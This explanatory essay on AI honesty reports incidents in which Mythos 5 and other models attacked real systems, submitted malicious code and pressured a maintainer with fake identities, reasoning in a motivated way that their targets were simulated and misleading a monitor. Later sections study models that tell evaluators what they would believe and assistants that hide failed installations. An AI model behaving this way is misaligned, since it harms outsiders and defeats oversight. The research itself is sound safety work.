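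But a false prompt can excuse an AI only until the AI has seen enough evidence against it. Suppose an AI starts out 99% sure that its prompt is right and the internet is simulated, and each response from the network is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the responses are independent, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the internet is real at 71% after five responses and above 98% after eight. By comparison, Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. An AI can avoid this conclusion by assuming that a good simulation would produce exactly the same responses as the real internet, but then no response could count as evidence against the prompt.

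### How the models treated the evidence

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew much of the July explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task.

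The clearest evidence of bias came from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each response from the incident separately. The copies classed 79% of the responses as signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so in only 1% of its actions during the incident. At one point it noted that the repository's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

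Anthropic also replayed parts of each incident with changes to what the model saw:

| | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it said about the target | Real, but part of the exercise | Simulated | Simulated, until it recognised a company |
| Responses classed as real in the incident | not reported | 1% | 31% |
| Responses classed as real when seen separately | not reported | 79% | 66% |
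| Effect of more signs that the target was real | Almost none (69% to 67% went on) | Admitted it might be real, but went on as often | Stopped when all the evidence was unambiguous, then looked for simulated targets |
| What stopped the attack completely | A note that access was prohibited | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | A sentence in its own reasoning that the target was real |

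The July account described the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

The false statement about the internet had little effect on Opus 4.7, because the model had correctly identified the company it was attacking as real. It wrongly assumed that somebody had given permission. When the company's system displayed a banner prohibiting access, the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company fell from 69% to 23%. The model therefore needed information about authorisation to correct its error, and more evidence that the company existed would not have helped.

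Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Just before it committed to publishing the package, stronger evidence raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The plain statement in the table stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

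Its answers to questions were also inconsistent. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Even if the 5% had been accurate, that risk of attacking strangers was a good reason to stop. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told the answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise.

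The model's past actions seemed to make it more likely to continue. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before the decision, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also saw it in the other two incidents.

Tools that read the models' internal activity gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. In 19% of the actions in which Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, one tool produced descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

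Some of the trouble came from the lack of a way to quit. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times and eventually attacked outside systems that it mistook for part of the exercise. When Anthropic offered the internal research model a way to quit without a penalty, it quit within four turns in every replay that began when it discovered its target was gone.

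The false claim also misled another AI system. Anthropic gave an automated monitor the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

### Telling the model that its target was real

A separate incident better tests how much a false belief explains. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the scope of the exercise, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer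 refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

Here too, some of the models had received false information. In several runs, a badly configured prompt led the model to treat the task as impossible without going beyond the intended scope. But it also took unauthorised actions in some runs where its instructions were correct.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack on the open-source project. In a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, while a program without internet access imitated the outside world's responses.

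With about four corrections added, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. If a false belief had been the whole cause, the corrections should have stopped the attack well before that section was added.

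Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid arguments in Mythos 5's reasoning for the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, but none for the conclusion that the maintainer was real. For example, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, probably in the service of finishing the task, and acknowledge that their evidence about its origin in training is indirect. The one-sided errors count against the explanation that the corrections never really changed the model's belief and that it just gave the answers the questioner seemed to want. However, Slocum and colleagues' model with the false law of gravity also treated the same claim differently from one task to another.

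Anthropic's replay of the same incident suggests that timing and wording matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), an explicit warning about harm to real people, placed in the model's notes before the attack began, lowered the chance of an attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped in 2% of replays without new evidence and in 5% with it.

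These results are compatible with AISI's. Anthropic warned the model early that its actions could harm real people, while AISI's 16 additions came after the model had prepared the attack and mostly described the maintainer. AISI's explicit prohibition, under which 12% of runs still ended in an attack, had an effect close to that of Anthropic's warning. An AI that has already chosen a plan may need an instruction as well as accurate information about the world.

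Other models showed similar behaviour to different degrees. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) gives figures of 0% to 13% for three other models in Anthropic's replay, against 83% for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

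The newer Claude models may be better behaved, or they may be better at recognizing a test. They suspected that the exercise was about alignment much more often than Mythos 5 did, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

The replays also relied on false information. The researchers told the models that the maintainer was real and that they were on the real internet, but a program invented every response, so a model that called its surroundings simulated was right. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of the 100-scenario runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and the researchers left it out of the maintainer replay because it was so aware of the simulation. Mythos 5 wrote this in less than 10% of runs, so such suspicion probably doesn't explain most of its attacks.

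Deliberately false information could become a larger problem as models learn how developers test them. If developers write "this target is real" as often in simulated tests as in real tasks, the sentence gives the AI no information about which situation it is in. An AI that knew this would be right to ignore the sentence, even when it was true.

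## Learning what people would say instead of what is true

An AI may correct for every omission and falsehood in its data and still give false answers. If the people who supplied its training answers had less information than it does, it can learn to give the answers they would believe instead of its own more accurate conclusions.

### A diamond, a crack and a camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated equipment. Its predictor uses recent camera footage and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions whose footage they rate highest. Some actions might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a diamond that is gone. People who see only the footage would rate these actions as highly as ones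 that protect the diamond.

To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. People could therefore avoid such plans if they could get an honest answer about whether the diamond is still there. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to give honest answers about things that people can't observe for themselves.

The obvious approach is to add an answering module that reads the predictor's internal state, train it on questions that people can answer confidently, and hope that it also answers harder ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different modules that this training could produce.

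Suppose a robot arm repairs the cracked housing of machine 417, and a manager who watches through a camera asks whether the housing is still cracked. The first module, the direct translator, would work like this:

1. Take the predictor's internal state, which might record the material at every point in space.
2. Convert it into human concepts. A gap running through the metal counts as a crack, whether or not the camera can see it.
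3. Answer from the result.

The other module, the human simulator, would take a different route:

1. Take only the footage and the arm's movements from the predictor.
2. Work out what a person who saw them would believe.
3. Answer with that belief.

The arm can weld the crack shut or hide it behind a painted panel:

| What the arm does | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
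|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A crack | Cracked | Cracked |
| Welds the crack in a way people can follow | A smooth housing | Sound | Sound |
| Fits a panel that is too short | A panel with a crack at each end | Cracked | Cracked |
| Fits a perfect panel in a way nobody can follow | A smooth housing | Cracked | Sound |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and both modules get them right. The modules give different answers only in the last case, which people would label wrongly, so it can't go into the training data. A million more examples like the first three would not show which module the training has produced.

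If the labels contain predictable mistakes, training will favour the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the human simulator reproduces those mistakes. Yudkowsky's argument about human ratings relies on the same point.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to exploit the difference between the modules. If two situations look identical on camera, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, the human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so developers could reward modules whose answers differ. But nobody can check whether the answers differ for the right reason. A module could earn the reward by imitating people and changing its answer whenever some irrelevant part of the predictor's state changed.

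### Why imitation may be easier to learn

Neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first, so it matters whether the direct translator or the simulator is simpler. The direct translator seems simpler at first, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people draw conclusions from what they see.

However, the simulator's size depends only on how people think, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while translation can become more complicated without any obvious limit. If the predictor represents rigid objects, it is easy to work out from its representation how many people are in a room. If it represents the world as molecules, then atoms, then fields, each step adds another layer to the translation. A language model may also have learned much of the simulator already, since predicting human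 text requires a good model of what people believe.

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to favour the direct translator and then tried to break each one:

| Proposal | How imitation could survive |
|---|---|
| Have someone tamper with the camera in secret and label the case truthfully | The module reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts, and misses only tampering that depends on facts no human knows |
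| Use AI assistants to teach the labellers more | Training may discover facts more cheaply than any assistant can explain them |
| Penalise complicated modules | Translation is the more complicated option if the predictor is large enough |
| Penalise slow modules | Reasoning like a human may be quick enough in the training cases |
| Penalise modules that wait for the finished footage | The module may work out early on that nobody will notice a theft |
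| Penalise answers that don't fit together across cases | The module may learn to keep its answers consistent |

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" found the penalty on slow modules more promising than most approaches. The predictor has already worked out what is happening, and the direct translator can reuse that computation. The paper could not rule out that some set of training cases would make this advantage decisive.

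Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any future AI, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe one plausible case in which it fails. The table therefore shows that none of these proposals is guaranteed to work, but not how often a real network would end up as a human simulator. The counterexamples also assume a predictor that reasons with a tidy network of variables and probabilities. The researchers accept that this is a simplification, but they doubt that a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train.

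### When the AI's concepts don't match ours

Even a perfect direct translator leaves out information that people have no concepts for. Suppose an AI tracks bacteria, but its users have never heard of them. It has identified which of 16 equally likely infections Alice has, but it can only tell them that she is "sick", so the translation loses 4 bits. To the users, sickness will seem to come and go at random. If they also lacked the concept of sickness, Alice's coughing would seem random too.

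The same can happen with machine 417. An AI might represent thousands of microscopic flaws in the metal housing that will join up next week. If the manager asks whether the housing is cracked, the AI can honestly answer "no" even though the housing will break.

There is a good argument that this loss is often tolerable. Flaws that people can't describe matter to them only if they eventually cause something people can describe, so the manager should ask whether the housing will break this month. This works if the AI has predicted the consequences. An AI that chose a plan for its long-term effects must have reasoned about them in some form, and people could ask about that reasoning. But an AI that looks only a few days ahead may have no answer about next year.

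Some questions have no clear answer even when the AI knows every relevant fact. A branching network of hairline fractures could count as one crack or as forty. An AI that classifies plants by their chemistry may have no category that matches "tree", and an honest translator may find no answer for plants near the edges of the human category. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

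Mismatched concepts also undermine the more ambitious proposal of finding the model of the world that predicts best and having people adopt it. That model might have no variable for "diamond", and people who adopted it could predict the footage without knowing how to answer their original question. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which parts of the AI's reasoning don't correspond to any concept people would recognise.

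### What the impossibility theorem proves

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, networks of variables joined by arrows. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for the reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

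In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects all three measurements, but nobody measures it directly. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the reward, because developers can't base a reward on something they don't observe.

They define an answer as truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's own model of the world, M, given what the AI observes:

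honest answer = the value y with the highest P_M(Y = y | observations)

A football referee who trusts a linesman and repeats a mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. The definition of honesty covers only the single best guess. When the factory's inspector worked in poor light, a machine she marked had a 31% chance of being faulty, so the honest answer would be "sound", although a manager would want to know about the 31% chance.

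An agent is robustly capable if it does as well as possible under every change in its circumstances. If its wind gauge jams at zero, for example, it stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues prove that, for almost all environments of a certain type, an agent close enough to this ideal must have an accurate model of the world. If its observations also determine the answer to a question, its best guess is always right. An answer is then honest exactly when it is true, so rewarding true answers rewards honesty.

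But developers can reward only what an evaluator judges to be true. The next theorem covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes in training, meaning that for some question, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Training rewards answers that match the verdict, so every robustly capable agent will give the evaluator's wrong answer to that question. Random mistakes don't have this effect as long as the true answer remains the most likely verdict.

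The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training and at least one outside it. The proof is short:

1. Compare two goals, giving the true answer and giving the answer that the evaluator believes.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same behaviour is best for both goals.
3. An agent that pursues the evaluator's approval therefore gets a perfect score.
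4. In some new situation the evaluator is wrong, and this agent repeats the error while knowing better.
5. If the training method is indifferent between agents with perfect scores, it may produce this one.

Such training therefore can't guarantee an honest agent. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a dishonest one is, and the chance could be 1% or 99%.

Friedl and colleagues' theorem applies to methods that are "indifferent" between two agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, the method could produce either. Their abstract states the result more broadly, as ruling out certainty for any feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour. But training algorithms are more likely to produce some networks than others, even among networks that behave identically. If developers could show that their algorithm is more likely to produce honest ones, the theorem would not apply to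 it. At present nobody can show this, so the theorem describes current training reasonably well.

The theorem about learnable mistakes is further from practice because it assumes an agent that gets the most reward possible. The students in the weak-to-strong experiments had limited training and avoided many of their teachers' errors.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers share the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the AI is never mistaken about what it observes. The problem is harder to define without the first two assumptions, and Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question refers to nothing in the AI's model.

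### Reading the answer from inside the model

One way around the theorem is to use a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, to separate true statements from false ones. If the model represents the truth internally, a probe might detect it even when the model's answer is false.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained separate probes on five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. Probes scored above 0.95 on the type they were trained on and also did well on the other four.

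Ying and colleagues then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. The model first answered a science or maths question, then was asked it again by a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. The probes scored about 0.55 on these lies, little better than guessing. This is discouraging for ELK, because a sycophantic model gives the answer the listener already believes, much as a human simulator does.

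However, a probe trained on all the types of truth and lies together did well on each of them. Probes also transferred better to sycophantic lies before the model was trained as a chat assistant (0.74) than after (0.62). Ying and colleagues' result suggests that a general truth signal exists and that probes trained on narrow data miss it, whereas *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) had concluded from similar failures that models have no universal representation of truth. But training the broad probe required examples of sycophantic lies labeled as lies, which nobody has for questions that no human can judge.

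*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) traces another failure to the same ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe. If the answer a task prescribes is true in all of a probe's training examples, the probe can't tell truth from the prescribed answer, wherever in the model it is applied. When the examples included cases where the two differ, a probe separated true from false perfectly. Reading a model's internals therefore still requires cases that distinguish the two.

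Probe results are also hard to interpret. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds. But it also found that the direction in a model's activity that marks a claim as believed in a past era was almost unrelated to the direction that marks it as true. Models may therefore keep "people believed this" separate from "this is true", which offers some hope for ELK because a direct translator would need that separation.

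Another approach trains a second language model to answer questions about the first one's internal activity. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models, called oracles, on about a million examples and tested them on models trained to hide information. Some of the tested models gave hints about a word they had learned never to say, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looks inside a model. On models that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle.

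These oracles found information that appeared nowhere in the text, which is progress. But the researchers already knew the answers to the training questions, so an oracle could also learn to report what a person would conclude from the activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on the activity of models with a secret could leave an oracle unable to detect the concept it was supposed to reveal.

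The Alignment Research Center has moved towards studying why a model predicts a good picture. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to use the mechanism behind that prediction to tell whether the model predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault or predicts tampering. In the factory example, the model would normally predict a smooth housing because it predicts a weld. If the prediction came from somewhere else in the model, the manager could reject the plan without knowing anything about panels.

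### Relying on how models generalise

Developers can also hope that models naturally extend honest answers from easy questions to hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested this with a probe that learned only from statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe then had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. On the same scale as before, it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

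Other results in the paper were worse. When the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, although the character was right only half the time. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. When asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. They were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no factual answer, as about maths. No method was reliable across all the tests.

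Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, described the evaluator to the model during training. The model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the imaginary evaluator was. The prompt stated the level of suggestibility. After training, they told the model that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level not used in training.

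The model then agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. However, only six of the nine training runs worked. In a second experiment, the method made a model trained on slanted political articles more even-handed (64.8% against 49.8%), but the original model, without this training, scored 82.0%. Developers also have to know the evaluator's weakness to describe it in the training cases.

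The "Scientist AI" proposal would build the distinction between truth and belief into the system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a sentence in the training data isn't true just because someone wrote it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design that labels verified measurements and proofs in the data as facts, and everything else as a record that some source made a claim. The system must also estimate the probability that each claim is true. One underlying fact can explain what many sources wrote, so it should be a better explanation than a separate imitation of each source.

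Friedl and colleagues say their theorems apply to this kind of system too, so its honesty depends on whether training favours factual explanations. Without verified facts about similar machines, the system also couldn't tell whether five inspectors who pass machine 417 are right or are all making the same mistake.

### Testing whether a model knows better

Models often give false answers to questions they can answer correctly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested this by putting models under pressure to lie. Highly capable models got over 70% of facts right when asked neutrally, but under pressure no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Larger models got more facts right but were not more honest.

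Developers can reduce such lying with prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception, the two methods that worked best in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Simple methods also do well at detecting lies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied open-weight models that conceal what they know about censored subjects, and found that asking a model whether its own answer was true worked well. Anthropic found that in some cases, detectors fine-tuned for the task barely beat models only prompted to spot lies.

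A model that says something false may be mistaken rather than lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, argue that many earlier tests didn't rule this out. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue, and it might instead have come to believe the claim or learned to repeat it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of test models and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They also built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning.

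In all of these tests, the researchers could recognise a lie because they knew the right answer. A human simulator would pass any such test that its evaluators can grade correctly. To catch one, developers need questions that the evaluators in training get wrong but someone else can answer correctly, such as a mechanic who takes the panel off machine 417.

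## When feedback rests on what the human can see

In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and gave feedback on its attempts to grasp a ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explain that the hand sometimes got positive feedback when it was only in front of the ball, because on video it seemed to be holding the ball. The raters were approving of a grasp that had not happened, but the hand was trained as if they had approved of what it really did.

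Lang and colleagues prove where this mistake leads when an AI learns from comparisons and the judge sees only part of each outcome.

### Why training maximises appearance

Suppose a judge compares two episodes of an AI's work. The true return of an episode, G, is the total reward she would give it if she could see every state the AI passed through. Standard preference training assumes that she does see everything, and that she chooses like this:

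P(prefers first) = σ(β × (G(first) − G(second)))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably she picks the better episode.

In reality she has only an observation, such as a video or a log. Her belief matrix, B, has a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible episode, and each entry is the probability she gives to that episode after seeing that observation. Say a video shows a smooth housing on machine 417, and she is 80% sure that the robot arm welded the crack and 20% sure that it hid the crack behind a panel. If a weld is worth 10 points to her and a panel −10, she values what she sees at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 points. Lang and colleagues call this value the observation return, G_obs. It is the same for both repairs because they look the same.

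From here the argument takes three steps:

1. The judge's choices depend on the gap in G_obs between the two episodes.
2. The training method assumes that they depend on the gap in G. Since σ never gives the same probability for two different gaps, the method must infer a return with exactly the gaps of G_obs.
3. The inferred return is therefore G_obs plus some constant. The constant doesn't change which behaviour scores best, so an AI that maximises the inferred return maximises how good its work looks.

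The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that an episode always produces the same observation. It doesn't require the AI to intend to deceive anyone.

The one exception is a judge who knows exactly how the AI behaves in every situation and reasons perfectly. Her errors would cancel out, so the average apparent return would equal the average true return, even if she saw nothing the AI did. But she would need to know the AI's behaviour before rating it, and training keeps changing that behaviour.

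### Two ways to look better and do worse

The judge overestimates an episode if G_obs is higher than G, and underestimates it if G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, in each case comparing the AI with one that behaves as well as possible:

- Deceptive inflation: the AI increases the judge's average overestimation and looks better overall.
- Overjustification: the AI reduces her average underestimation, but its true return falls. It pays a real cost to prove that its work is good.

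Overjustification is a failure even though informing the judge is usually desirable. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that if maximising apparent return leads to worse behaviour than the best available, at least one of these failures must occur. Average apparent return minus average true return equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. An AI that looks better than the best one but does worse has a larger gap between apparent and true return, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

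### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues work out the numbers for their assistant that installs drivers and can hide its error messages. After installing the drivers, it may try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The judge sees only the log. With a penalty of one point for hiding an error, the possible outcomes after the drivers are in place are:

| What happened | True return | What the log shows about CUDA |
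|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Success |
| CUDA failed, error logged | −4 | An error |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Nothing |
| The assistant didn't try | 1 | Nothing |

A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean either of the last two. If the judge gives a probability h to a hidden failure, the silent log is worth 1 − 6h to her, while a logged error is worth −4. She therefore prefers silence to an honest error message whenever h is below 5/6, so even a judge who is 80% sure that the assistant hid a failure will teach it to hide failures. If the penalty for hiding is r points instead of one, she prefers silence when h is below 5/(5 + r). Her suspicion protects her only if she also strongly dislikes hidden errors. With a penalty of 20 points, a suspicion above 20% is enough.

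Suppose CUDA installs successfully half of the time and h is 50%. Installing it with errors logged has an average return of 3.5, both true and apparent. Installing it with errors hidden has a true return of 3 but an apparent return of 4.5, so standard training chooses it, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

More suspicion doesn't always help. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the best plan is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But a judge who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values the silent log at −4.4. An attempt with errors logged looks better, at −2.5, so the assistant engages in overjustification by trying an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

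A trusting judge wouldn't fix this case either, because the assistant would then try the installation and hide the errors. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is below one in three but not zero, standard training doesn't lead to the best plan, however suspicious the judge is. Stopping always produces a silent log. Trying with the errors hidden produces the same log if the installation fails and a visible success if it works, so on average it looks better than stopping.

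### Telling the learner what the judge believes

Standard training fails here partly because its observation model is wrong. Lang and colleagues tested a version that uses the judge's belief matrix to infer rewards that would explain her choices given what she believed, and then finds the best behaviour under those rewards.

They tested it on the CUDA task and on a second task, in which the assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python package. By default, the NumPy log reports only errors, so a success leaves no message. A detailed log also reports successes, but the judge dislikes its length. The judge was simulated, and the learner received the judge's exact choice probabilities.

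| Task and chance of success | Judge's belief about a silent log | Best behaviour | Standard training | Training with the belief matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Install, log errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Stop after the drivers | Install, log errors | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Install, default log | Don't install | Install, default log |
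| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Install, default log | Install, detailed log | Install, default log |

Standard training failed in all four cases, and using the belief matrix produced the best behaviour in three. In the third row, installing NumPy is worth 5 points, and the trusting judge gives the assistant 4.5 points even when it does nothing.

Three successes out of four is less impressive than it sounds. Only the two NumPy successes follow from the theory. According to the theory, the judge's choices in both CUDA cases don't contain enough information to determine her goal, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. The simulated judge also matched the learner's model of her exactly, which no real judge would.

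### When different goals produce the same feedback

The failure in the first row would remain with a perfect model of the judge and unlimited comparisons. To see why, go back to the robot arm and the manager who is 80% sure that a smooth housing means a weld. She might have either of these goals:

| | Weld | Panel over the crack | Visible crack | Her value for a smooth housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
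| Goal 1 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 |
| Goal 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 |

Under both goals she prefers a smooth housing to a visible crack by 6 points, so she makes the same choices with the same probabilities. But an AI that infers goal 1 will weld the crack, while one that infers goal 2 will hide it. Knowing that she is 80% sure doesn't help the AI tell the goals apart, because both calculations already use that number.

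Moving from goal 1 to goal 2 subtracts 5 points from a weld and adds 20 to a panel, and 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 20 = 0. Mathematicians call the set of all such invisible changes the kernel of B, or ker B. Some of these changes may be impossible if the return has to be a sum of rewards for individual states. The set of returns that can arise in this way is im Γ, the image of the function Γ that adds up the rewards. The ambiguity theorem states that unlimited comparisons and a correct B determine the true return only up to a constant and a member of

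ker B ∩ im Γ

which is the set of changes that are both invisible to the judge and possible as sums of rewards. If this set contains only zero, the feedback determines the goal.

The NumPy task shows how im Γ can help. A silent log might mean a success or no attempt, an ambiguity similar to that of the weld and the panel. Here, though, the learner can work out the combined value of the steps in an episode with no attempt from other episodes that the judge can identify. It can then subtract that value from the judge's value for the silent log to find the value of a silent success.

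Changing what the judge sees can also help identify her goal. Suppose that from a second camera she thinks a weld and a panel are equally likely. A smooth housing is then worth 0 to her under goal 1 and 7.5 under goal 2, so her choices would reveal which goal she has, even though she still can't tell a weld from a panel in any single video. Prior knowledge of what factory managers want would also make goal 1 more likely, but that knowledge doesn't come from her feedback.

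Without such help, modelling the judge correctly can make things worse. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions, which could be a weld, a panel and a new housing. The judge can't tell the first two apart and likes them equally, but she recognises the third and likes it best. Standard training gets this right, but a learner that uses the belief matrix might settle on another goal that fits the feedback, including one that ranks the panel above the new housing. Such a learner needs a rule for choosing among the goals that fit, or for acting cautiously while several remain, which Lang and colleagues leave to future work.

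### How accurate the belief model must be

A blurred picture is easier to correct for than a blind spot. Suppose a weld is worth 10 points more than a panel, and the manager's camera gives her only a weak clue. One kind of picture leaves her 60% sure of a weld, and the other leaves her 60% sure of a panel. The first picture looks only 2 points better to her, because (0.6 − 0.4) × 10 = 2. An AI that has the 60% figure can divide those 2 points by 0.2 to recover the original 10.

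If the AI thought she was only 55% sure, it would divide by 0.1 and infer a difference of 20 points. The same mistake would matter much less with a clearer camera. If she were 95% sure and the AI assumed 90%, it would infer a difference of 11.25 points. The AI would get the ranking right in both cases, but with the blurred camera it might pay for a weld that isn't worth the cost.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases without ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix is wrong by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then:

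error in the inferred return ≤ ρ × (size of the true return) × K

K depends only on the true B and on which returns are possible. It becomes very large when B almost erases the difference between two goals, as the blurred camera does. The theorem guarantees that a small enough error in B is harmless, but when K is large, the error may have to be smaller than anyone can achieve. The theorem also doesn't help if there is ambiguity, because then even the correct B leaves several goals possible.

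### Beliefs about features

A larger obstacle is that nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events behind a log. Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with a more realistic theory in which the judge thinks in features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. She values an episode by adding up the weights of the features she believes it has, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present.

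In one example, a reviewer rates pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If she never notices a security flaw in any of the code, her ratings contain no information about how she feels about such flaws. A learner could then give flaws a positive weight and still match every rating.

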